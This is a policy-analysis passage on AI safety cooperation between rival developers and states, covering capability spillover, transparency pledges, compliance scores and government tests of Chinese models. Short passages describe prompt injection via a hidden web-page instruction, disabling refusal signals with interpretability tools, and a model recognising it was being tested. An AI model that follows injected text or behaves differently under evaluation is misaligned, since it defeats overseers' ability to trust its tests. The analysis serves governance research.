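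The estimates for states also don't carry over to companies. Unlike a state, a company can move abroad, merge with a competitor or close a product line at short notice, and its government can forbid a deal or punish it for refusing one. An odds ratio of 1.4 for power reactors can't be applied to a set of safety tests. The explanations behind the estimates apply better, because one can check them in a single company by asking whether it lacks skill or willingness, and what it would lose if the help stopped.

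## Technical analysis and expert judgement on which AI safety help can be shared

When an outside developer is willing to meet safety standards but lacks the skill, a standards group has to decide which skills it can share without strengthening a competitor or exposing its own members. Few rivals have tried sharing AI safety skills, so most guidance comes from technical arguments and expert opinion about what governments and companies would accept.

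### Why safety help also adds capability

A model that reliably does what its user wants is both safer and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. People compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained further to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give dangerous instructions. It also turned systems that only continued a text into assistants that people pay for.

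Testing has a similar side effect. To find out whether a model can help with a dangerous task, testers have to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since put the instruction into their products. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when testers ask plainly and 45% when they use a better technique. A developer that learns the technique can measure the model's hacking ability more accurately, but can also use it to get the model to solve more than twice as many of the tasks.

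Safety help can also increase a developer's sales without changing what its models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer that removes this obstacle can sell more and spend the money on stronger models.

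Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between advancing the whole field and helping a rival catch up with the leader. If a new training method helps everyone equally, the leader keeps its lead but dangerous systems arrive sooner. If a method is already standard among leading developers, giving it to an outside developer does little to advance the frontier but narrows the gap. A government may object to only one of these effects, so it helps to know which.

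### What each kind of help gives away

The last column of this table gives rough judgements, because nobody has measured capability spillover across these kinds of help.

| Help | What the recipient gains | What it could misuse | What the giver reveals | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Warning of failures it has not yet had | Details of attacks that worked | Its own weaknesses | Low |
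| Risk categories | Shared terms and thresholds | Very little | Which dangers it takes seriously | Very low |
| Evaluation methods | More reliable measurements | Elicitation techniques | How it gets the best out of its models | Moderate |
| Dangerous-capability test sets | Questions it lacks the experts to write | A score to aim for when building a dangerous model | Specialist knowledge of weapons or infrastructure | Moderate |
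| Misuse safeguards | Working filters | A copy on which to practise attacks | What it blocks and how | Low |
| Training methods for alignment | A more controllable model | Obedience to harmful instructions | Part of the recipe for its products | High |
| Interpretability tools | A way to look for hidden goals | A way to find and disable safeguards | Facts about its own models, if it built the tools on them | Uncertain |
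| Security against theft | Protection for its model weights | Concealment from inspectors | Its own defences | Very low |

An incident report can be useful without most of its detail. For example, a developer that learns a hidden instruction on a web page made another company's agent delete files can start checking its own agents without seeing the instruction. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss failures that developers notice privately. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on how serious an incident must be before a developer reports it and who should receive the report.

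Shared risk categories make such reports comparable. A developer learns little from the categories, but they can help prevent misunderstandings. American and Chinese weapons engineers once misunderstood each other over a single word that means both safety and security, and AI has many more ambiguous terms. Casper and colleagues also include risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer has to act, and think competitors may find it in their own interest to share them.

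The group can test a developer's model and share the results without sharing the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that a secure computing environment can keep test data private during an evaluation. Keeping the questions private stops the developer from training its model on them, which would inflate the score. It also lets the group withdraw its help later, which a deal needs.

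A filter on a company's servers can't prevent misuse of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, because users run the model on their own machines. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend shared filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data. They consider careful choice of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Such filters would suit outside developers that publish their weights. But people could also use them to collect dangerous text, so a group offering this help might prefer to clean the data set itself and return the result. The developer would then have to show the group its data.

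Alignment training has the highest spillover because it changes how well a model follows instructions of any kind, and it works equally well for an owner with bad intentions. Interpretability tools, which let researchers look inside a network for the patterns behind its answers, are harder to judge, and Bucknall and colleagues did not rate them. Researchers have used such tools on open-weight models to find the internal signal behind refusals and switch it off. But a giver can develop and demonstrate the tools on open models without revealing anything about its own.

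Help with security has almost no spillover, but it conflicts with transparency. Defences that stop thieves from taking a developer's weights also keep out foreign intelligence services, which may be the group's only way of seeing what the developer does. A group would be wise to settle its inspection rights before it helps with security. Bucknall and colleagues accept that each developer must keep its particular defences confidential, so they propose shared standards and ways for a third party to confirm that a developer meets them without access to the weights. Countries have long written cryptographic standards together while keeping their own systems secret.

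### How Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas

Bucknall and colleagues considered rival states working together on AI safety research, with the United States and China as their main case. They asked whether the work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information such as weaknesses in the power grid, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They then rated four areas of research:

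| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
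| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to sharing because it checks a claim someone has already made. A verifier receives a model and a data set and only confirms or refutes that the developer trained the model on that data, whereas an evaluator might examine the model to discover what data the developer used. The parties can decide in advance which facts to check, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

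The remaining risks come from building and using the checks. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and a partner that helps design a verification device could hide a flaw in it that lets the partner fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the devices in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Writing them together mostly records what all sides already know, so little can leak. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues describe how a world trade rule on international standards has helped China justify enforcing standards that Chinese firms had promoted, though they regard such cases as exceptions.

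Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to computing clusters. A cluster can train a dangerous model as easily as it can run a safety experiment, though partners are more likely to notice misuse if they share the cluster. Evaluations are risky to share because of the elicitation problem and, in fields such as biological weapons, because they require expert knowledge that governments keep secret. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content carries much less risk, so a single rating for all evaluations hides large differences in risk.

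These ratings are based on argument and earlier literature, not experiments or surveys. The paper also did not try to compare the benefits of the four areas, which matters for safety deals. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that the other side doesn't know, but this also makes them a weak inducement. Verification mechanisms help a group check a developer's promises, but the developer benefits only if it wants others to believe it. The two areas with the best ratings are therefore more useful for the transparency half of a deal than for the assistance half. The help a developer would most want, such as computing power or expert testing, falls in the areas with worse ratings.

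The ratings for evaluations may also be out of date. Casper and colleagues report that models have since surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A technique for drawing out these skills is more useful to an attacker now than when the skills were weak.

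### A testing protocol and a trained safeguard

Ding found that a country could share simple nuclear safety measures just by describing them, and a published testing protocol is similar. It lists the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that should cause concern, so a competent team can follow it without meeting the people who wrote it.

Some evidence suggests that this already happens. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations were converging with American and British ones and used shared methods. It also notes that Chinese laboratories acknowledged Western tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. Publication spread the methods, as a public speech once spread the idea of a coded lock, but did not oblige anyone to use them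 or report the results.

Much like a modern lock deep inside a warhead, a safeguard trained into a model is hard to share without revealing the design around it. Suppose a developer wants its model to refuse to help with biological weapons but still answer a medical student's questions. Its staff choose which texts to leave out of training, write thousands of borderline requests with good answers, train the model, test it with attacks, and adjust the training data when it refuses too much or too little. Much of the skill is in small decisions that nobody writes down. To teach that skill, the giver's engineers would have to see the recipient's data and unfinished model, and they would reveal a good deal about how they train their own models.

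By Ding's reasoning, help this complex requires an existing working relationship. American and Chinese AI researchers have a closer one than weapons engineers had in the 1990s. They write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But university co-authors do not necessarily know how a company trains its best model. Close contact also spreads capabilities. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

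Sharing an AI safety filter differs from sharing a nuclear lock because software is easy to copy. A company can hand over a finished filter without teaching anyone how to make it, whereas a warhead lock has to fit a particular bomb. The recipient might still refuse a filter it can't fully inspect, for the same reason that Pakistan distrusted American locks.

Attackers also differ in how many attempts they get. A thief with a locked bomb has one bomb and a few guesses, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards in private, as often as they like. Casper and colleagues say that removing them is relatively easy. Complex help could therefore work technically and still protect nobody if the recipient then publishes the weights.

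Some models behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often produced text noting that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, according to Casper and colleagues. Publishing a testing protocol may make this worse, because the text can end up in the training data of later models. A protocol is easy to share but may need constant replacement, and the skill of writing new tests is hard to share.

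### A warning without the method

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

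Others had already learned of the discovery in stages. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned of recent discoveries by AI companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard from its American partner through classified channels, and on 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The public received only advice to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

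The companies can keep the method secret because the remedy doesn't depend on it. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how anyone would break the old version, and so can an AI developer in a country that has signed no agreement. Few dangers in AI models have such a ready-made remedy. A developer that hears of a new way around filters like its own can't easily fix them without learning roughly how the technique works, and it could then use that technique against other developers' filters.

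Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about earlier discoveries, explains how such checks normally work. If an attack is complete and runs in a few hours, its discoverers can release the code so anyone can confirm that it recovers keys. If the attack only makes codebreaking somewhat faster, a computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the claimed result.

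A laboratory with a complete attack could prove that the attack works without revealing the method. A sceptic would create a fresh key, and the laboratory would return a forged signature that only the key's owner should be able to make. This test doesn't work for an attack that still needs too much computing power to run. In December the British agency's confirmation had to take the place of a public check, but that confirmation may not persuade a government that distrusts Britain and the United States.

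Vagueness also caused problems. The NSA issued its warning two days after Anthropic had published unrelated research on the newer standards, and did not make clear whether the two were connected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody.

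The December statement nevertheless revealed to rivals that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, which may be the most useful hint they could get. In the model of safety warnings described earlier, evidence of a danger speeds up rivals for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That argument is strong when defenders need months or years to replace their systems.

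Routine tests of what the models could do revealed the weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations unlikely to advance capabilities much, since a test measures a skill without improving it. But testing a sufficiently capable model can produce a working attack. If a standards group helps an outside developer run such tests, their deal should specify who hears about a dangerous result first and who decides whether to publish it. The developer's government will probably expect to be told first, as the American government was.

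### What experts expect

In July 2026, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues published *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute that asked experts which forms of cooperation were feasible. The project combined desk research, interviews and surveys, with Latin America as its main regional case. The general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, technical experts, academics and staff of international organisations. Twelve of the 17 worked in advisory roles.

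Respondents considered capacity-building (training and other help that strengthens institutions), incident reporting and shared risk categories the most feasible areas for cooperation. They considered sharing advanced details of models and giving access to computing power the least feasible. When asked about barriers, they mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments, in 67% of their responses. They thought public transparency requirements would improve trust most, followed by shared technical standards and an independent oversight body.

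The order is plausible, but the sample can't establish it. If two people changed their answers, a result would move by 12 percentage points. Ebner and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble recruiting women and experts in Africa, that many respondents skipped the open questions, and that companies were considerably underrepresented. The survey therefore mostly records what people outside AI companies think those companies would accept. Respondents gave the private sector the lowest average score for qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, 2.54 out of 5 compared with 3.67 for academics. The survey also treats capacity-building as one item, although a course for regulators and a month of engineering help for a developer are very different offers.

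Respondents from Latin America were more pessimistic. Most of them (55.6%) rated the chance of meaningful agreement on AI standards within two to three years at 2 out of 5. The regional percentages are consistent with a sample of only nine people.

The Singapore process included more of the people who build AI. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026, and contributors to the resulting consensus include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Casper and colleagues list some verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as "areas of mutual interest", and compare them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), named the same areas.

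The sources behind this agreement are not fully independent. Both editions take the list from work by Bucknall, and Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Fazl Barez and Bucknall all contributed to both the 2025 paper on rivals and the 2026 consensus. The definition also changed slightly. In 2025 it covered things that developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely, while the 2026 introduction describes them as carrying minimal downside risk. Low risk removes an objection to sharing but doesn't give a developer a reason to share, which the participation condition requires. The contributors were also agreeing on research priorities, which doesn't commit their employers to anything.

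A survey of AI experts in the United States and China would be more informative than either exercise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposed one that would ask what the risks are and which methods would best address them. It predicted many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, though the survey might reveal some unexpected common ground.

### What rivals have tried

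Competing companies have tested each other's models at least once. In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic did the same for four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. Each company let a rival publish unwelcome findings. This shows that commercial rivals can exchange evaluations, but both companies are American and the models were already on sale, so neither had to reveal an unreleased system.

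Governments have mostly run joint tests with friendly countries. The British and American safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, and a network of such institutes ran a pilot exercise using testing software from Britain and Singapore. The clearest joint product involving the rivals China and the United States is the international scientific report on AI safety. Its interim edition of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including both, and summarised existing research. China and the West have developed safety rules for companies in parallel, with separate sets of pledges. Bucknall and colleagues call this parallel development coordination, and distinguish it from collaboration, in which the parties do the work together.

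Actual cooperation does not match the ratings very well. There have been several real exercises in evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues considered one of the harder areas, while the hardware checks they favoured were still at an early stage of development. The most likely explanation is that partners who trust each other chose the work they found most useful, and the ratings were meant for partners who don't. Success between Britain and the United States is therefore weak evidence of how a test would go if an American institute ran it for a developer in Beijing.

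Better records of cooperation would help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national performance, gives its top grade in one category only to states with cross-border sharing arrangements, joint outputs and practical exercises. It separately assesses whether governments fund AI training programmes for other countries and whether their institutions publish safety tools that others can use. These criteria distinguish governments that have practised cooperation from those that have only joined an organisation, but they can't show whether any developer became safer as a result.

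## The record of AI developers' transparency commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have signed a series of pledges to disclose more about their models. Most of these pledges offer companies little in return except a better reputation, so they lack the technical assistance that a safety deal would provide. They still show what companies will agree to reveal when they give up little by doing so, and how much they reveal afterwards.

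Four major developers agreed at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Five later arrangements cover most of the leading developers:

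| Arrangement | Companies | What they disclose | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | A safety framework and how the company applies it | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | 17 | Models' capabilities, limitations and risks | No independent body | None stated, but the ministry behind them can regulate |
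| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a public questionnaire | Nobody verifies the answers | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 26 in full and one in part by August 2025 | Model documentation, safety reports and serious incidents, mostly to the regulator | The European Commission's AI Office | Closer supervision, and fines under the AI Act |
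| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10, depending on the list | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive test results | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None stated |

### Seoul and the Chinese commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and that those companies' absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. According to the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had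 joined by 7 February 2025, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to 20.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. A think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the effort. Some of the wording is identical to Seoul's, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired it. The main clauses compare as follows:

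| Subject | Seoul | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training; use internal and external testers | Test models for severe threats by simulating attacks on them |
| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and do not develop or release a model that can't be kept below them | No comparable thresholds |
| Disclosure | Publish the framework and how the company applies it, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | Be open with the government and the public about capabilities, limitations and risks |
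| Organisation | Assign responsibility, staff and money to the commitments | Build structures within the company that promote security |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | More comprehensive security for data and critical infrastructure |
| Open release | No separate clause | Adopt suitable safety measures for open-source projects |
| Research | Study risks and use AI on global problems | Much the same |

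The missing thresholds are the biggest difference. A company that promises only to test and disclose can publish an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking that promise. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to encourage its AI industry after a crackdown on technology firms, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text is stronger on open release, which matters more for companies such as DeepSeek that publish their weights.

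Neither text names an inspector or a penalty. A pledge organised under a Chinese ministry probably influences the companies more than its wording suggests, though. According to Singer, earlier pledges and recommendations from the same alliance formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores such a pledge risks offending the body that may write the next rule. But this pressure comes from the company's own government and gives a foreign standards group no right to see anything.

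Singer also describes a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international initiative before joining the international one. In 2023, China announced its own global AI governance plan two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration. If the pattern holds, parallel commitments are a step towards membership. CoCom's cooperating countries similarly went on to join its successor. So far the evidence for companies is mixed: MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list, but DeepSeek did not, and no Chinese company has signed the Paris Call.

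### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A signer must give the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each such model. It must also report serious incidents, within deadlines ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Much of this goes only to the regulator, so a company can comply fully while telling the public and its rivals little.

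By August 2025, 26 companies had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act. The Commission said it would supervise signers mainly by checking whether they followed the code, and would be lenient in the first year with those still putting it into practice. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3%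 of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Of the five arrangements, this one is the most like a safety deal, because developers that sign get simpler supervision and the Commission can withdraw it. Simpler supervision is an incentive because the law already applies to everyone in the market. Meta was choosing between two ways of complying with that law, so its refusal to sign is weak evidence of whether it would accept help in exchange for transparency if no such law applied.

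### The Hiroshima reports

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a system for reporting on the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

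Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies on the same points than the reports they publish in their own formats. But each company describes itself, chooses how much detail to give and faces no penalty for leaving out a failure.

An outside developer could answer the questions without its government joining anything, so this is one of the easiest ways to follow a group's practices without being a member. Because no Chinese developer took part in the first round, its answers are more useful for comparing companies that already accept the G7's approach than for learning about those outside it.

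### The Paris Call

The leaders of several countries and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero and the French nonprofit SaferAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, as Stanciuc reported.

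The declaration's firmest commitments are on basic disclosure and shutdown. According to the text published by Government.nl, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because companies may run their most capable systems internally for months before the public sees them. But the shutdown commitment doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone what it is running internally.

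The commitment to outside testing is more qualified, as developers will support it where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that already admits outside evaluators need not change anything, and one that admits none can argue that testing would be inconsistent with its existing practices. Developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models. They also recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

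The Paris signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. This would be easy to check if the signers set a date, but none of the Paris commitments has a deadline or a penalty. The Seoul commitments were stricter on timing because they required a specific document by a specific summit.

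The official texts of the declaration list different priorities. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The Dutch text and the French one, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. The difference may reflect a late edit, but verification is the part of a deal that the declaration most lacks.

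It also says little about assistance. The signers want to strengthen technical cooperation and make evaluation methods more accessible to countries in different regions. They say "clear incentives" can encourage developers to put safety first, but they don't specify any or tie assistance to disclosure. A developer outside the group therefore can't tell what it would gain by signing.

Five of the ten companies on the Canadian list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) had already signed the Seoul commitments. All five had also signed the EU code, as had Domyn, an Italian developer. The Paris Call mostly repeats promises these companies had made elsewhere, some of which were stricter.

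### Studies that score compliance

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to score because they required companies to publish a safety policy. By the end of 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with a published frontier safety policy. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so 60% of the 20 signers had kept their promise to publish one. The three Chinese signers and Mistral AI were not among the 12. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed, published a risk-management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

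In 2025, researchers at SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These low scores suggest that a company could keep the Seoul promise by publishing a vague document. They don't show that any company broke the promise, because the companies had not agreed to the criteria.

Another group of researchers, led by Jennifer Wang, scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The group wrote a detailed rubric for eight commitments and looked for public evidence that each company had carried them out. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company may have excellent security without disclosing it, so these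 scores measure disclosure better than conduct.

University researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers a wider range of information, including training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the drop doesn't prove that the same firms became more secretive. Still, it is evidence against a steady rise in disclosure as companies sign more pledges.

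The most useful comparison for outside developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In December 2025 its panel of experts graded eight companies using public documents and a company survey:

| Company | Signed in Seoul or joined later | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
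| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D |
| Meta | Yes | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D |
| Alibaba | No | D− |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a weak guide to its grade. Three signers received the same grade as DeepSeek, which did not sign. The three companies with higher grades had all published a safety framework before the Seoul summit opened, so early publication predicts the grades better than signing does. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers eight companies and the grades depend on the panel's judgement.

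These studies are all biased towards companies that publish a lot in English. Chinese developers may report to their regulators in ways that no public index can count, and American developers share some test results privately with their own government. The Paris Call is too recent for the scores to cover.

### Tests that needed no agreement

A government can learn some things about a developer without a promise from it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and test the model. The United States has done this repeatedly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, as NIST said when it released the first findings on DeepSeek.

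CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and ranked it above every Chinese model it had tested before. It assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after that model's release in June, according to NIST. The American government could test Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models in the same way, although Z.ai, unlike DeepSeek, had signed the commitments in Seoul.

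The most detailed of these tests was of Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. The company planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and CAISI published their results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not mention whether Moonshot agreed to the test or helped with it.

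One part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Models have to turn each flaw into a working attack and earn credit for intermediate steps. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

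The institutes also asked K3 to break into a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Other governments learned more about K3's hacking ability from these results than Moonshot would have had to tell them under a promise to disclose "capabilities and limitations". The test was also independent and used the same tasks for companies in both countries. A standards group that mainly wants to know what a released model can do may not need to offer technical assistance in exchange for that information.

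Even so, cooperation let the institutes test the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally can't do without the developer. They could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on one benchmark and was less certain than their estimates for other models. After an open release, testers can run any tests they like, but by then the developer can't recall the model.

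Testing a released model cannot reveal how the company trained it, which incidents the company has had, or what it is running internally. The developer also can't correct a mistake before publication if the testers don't consult it. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, so a Chinese company has some reason to see CAISI as an inspector working for a rival. Managed access by a more neutral body might produce less public information than an uninvited test but uncover more of the facts that matter before release.

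### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

On 23 October 2026, three months after the British and American test, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

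Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for four models:

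| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered version had improved by 57 points since K3, and the filter reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. It also remains useful as a coding assistant. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

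Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" by publishing weights (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

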